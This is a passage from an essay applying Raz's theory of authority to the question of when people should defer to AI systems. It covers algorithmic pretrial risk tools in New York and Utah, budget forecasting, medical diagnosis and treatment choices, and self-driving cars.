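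In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested an algorithm on those New York cases. They couldn't see what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges at random, and lenient judges had released many people like those whom strict judges jailed. Using those releases, the researchers estimated that the algorithm could cut crime (mostly measured by missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime.

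The judges seemed to have trouble recognising the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75 per cent risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. A model that imitated the judges did better than them, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

Courts mostly use much simpler tools, though. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. The score is how often a tool rates a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend as riskier than one who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

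Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial of the PSA, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw it made no fewer errors than judges who didn't. Another analysis found that the PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges were. Some judges also beat a more sophisticated algorithm, apparently because they picked up useful facts from the case file. These judges are like Raz's pharmacologist, who needn't defer to an authority about drugs. But a judge can't learn from a study of only 62 judges whether she would beat the algorithm too, and she may be tempted to assume that she would.

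Judges should therefore treat the current tools as advice, and they already seem to. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that judges in Virginia relied less on a sentencing tool after using it for a while.

For a defendant, whether an algorithm passes the test depends on whether he already knows his score. Suppose judges jail 30 of every 100 defendants and a better algorithm would jail 17 without increasing crime. Before he knows his score, he has good reason to prefer the algorithm. He also has reason to want consistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that some judges are systematically stricter than others with similar cases.

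Then he learns that he is one of the 17, with a predicted risk of 60 per cent. Of every 100 people with that score, 40 would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble. If he is one of the 40, jail doesn't help him do anything he has reason to do, and he may lose his job while he waits for trial. The state may still be justified in holding him, just as Raz thinks it may be justified in locking up someone with a dangerous disease. But that would be a justified use of force, not the algorithm serving him. He should at least be able to dispute the facts behind his score.

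A defendant may not get a hearing from a human judge either. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied Utah courts where judges made the first decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer.

The public has reasons both to prevent crime and to avoid jailing people needlessly. An algorithm that did better than judges on both would serve those reasons however people weighed them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Ashesh Rambachan, who found in the New York data that replacing judges' decisions only where they make systematic mistakes would be better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing all their decisions would also be better depended on the policy's goals.

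Imai and colleagues add that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, not what effect bail would have. If two defendants each have a 40 per cent risk, demanding money might prevent one from offending but make the other more likely to offend, for example because he loses his job while looking for the money. Their randomised trial in Utah included 9,855 cases. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the PSA, judges demanded money even though it would have recommended release. This fell to 46.1 per cent when they could see the PSA.

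The more weight people give to the harm bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. There may be no fact about whether the algorithm serves the public better until a legislature decides how much needless jailing it will accept to prevent a crime. Researchers can then test whether it does.

### Setting a national budget

A budget contains many predictions, such as how much a fuel tax will raise or how many people will claim a pension. An AI system might make these predictions as well as anyone, and officials could defer to it once it had a good record. But suppose a billion pounds would pay for either 80,000 hip operations or repairs to 300 schools. As with the valley hospitals, a system could get both numbers right without settling which one the country should choose.

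Everyone who pays tax or uses a public service also has a claim to take part in that choice. Hershovitz's objection applies fully here, because a government could follow an excellent budget and still have excluded its citizens from deciding on it. The verdict is therefore "not justified", though some parts of a budget would pass.

In Britain, the independent Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the official forecasts of revenue and borrowing since 2010, while ministers and parliament decide what to tax and spend. An AI system could take over much of the forecasting without changing who decides.

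Somebody would still have to watch for political choices that look like forecasts. For instance, a system that recommends projects by their long-term benefits must assume how much a benefit in 30 years is worth today. A low figure would favour pensions and hospital care now, while a high figure would favour railways and flood walls. Stone and Mittelstadt's point that accuracy doesn't make a decision-maker legitimate applies to the choice of that figure as much as to the whole budget.

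### Which verdicts better AI would change

The verdict on diagnosis is the most likely to change. The *Science* study tested an early version of a model from 2024, and newer systems are considerably better. Diagnosis therefore mainly lacks evidence that patients do better when doctors follow these systems. If large trials showed this, deference would be justified wherever the system had been tested, as long as enough doctors could still recognise its mistakes.

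The judge's verdict could change too. A better algorithm could use the case file as well as nine facts about the defendant, and could estimate the effects of bail in addition to predicting what he will do. Its accuracy would still be limited because some of what he does will depend on things that haven't happened yet.

Forecasts about plans should improve more slowly, because nobody can observe both what a plan did and what would have happened without it. Planners could help by running trials. For example, a region could choose at random which 20 of 40 towns get a new bus service first, then compare them with the other 20 to see how accurate the system's forecasts were.

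Better AI wouldn't change the conclusion about the budget, because more accurate forecasts don't give anyone the right to choose between schools and hip operations. It also wouldn't give a defendant who is jailed needlessly a reason of his own to be in jail, though it would reduce the number of such defendants.

Treatment is less straightforward. Suppose a system learned enough about the teacher to predict, 90 per cent of the time, what she would choose after a month's thought. It would do well on the first question, but she could still want to make the choice herself. If she were unconscious and the doctors couldn't wait, she would lose nothing by not choosing. If her daughter would guess her wishes correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the system might be the better guide. The same system could therefore justify deference when a patient is unconscious but only advise her when she is conscious.

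A verdict that deference is justified can also become wrong. Waymo's figures describe the software that drove those miles, and a company could release a version that is cheaper to run and less careful. Deference therefore stays justified only if someone keeps checking how the software performs.

### What the test can't decide

The five questions leave out whose reasons the test should consider. For driving, this hardly matters, because the passenger and the cyclist both want fewer crashes. For bail, the answers differ for the judge, the defendant and the public, and deciding which should count most requires a view about what courts are for.

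The questions also provide no way to weigh their answers against each other. Like the graduate choosing a career, the teacher may find that she can't compare the value of a more accurate choice with the value of making it herself. More data about the system wouldn't help if she already knows how accurate it is.

She can't tell from Raz's account where such cases begin and end. When one arises, the hospital shouldn't make choosing so slow and difficult that she gives up and follows the system.
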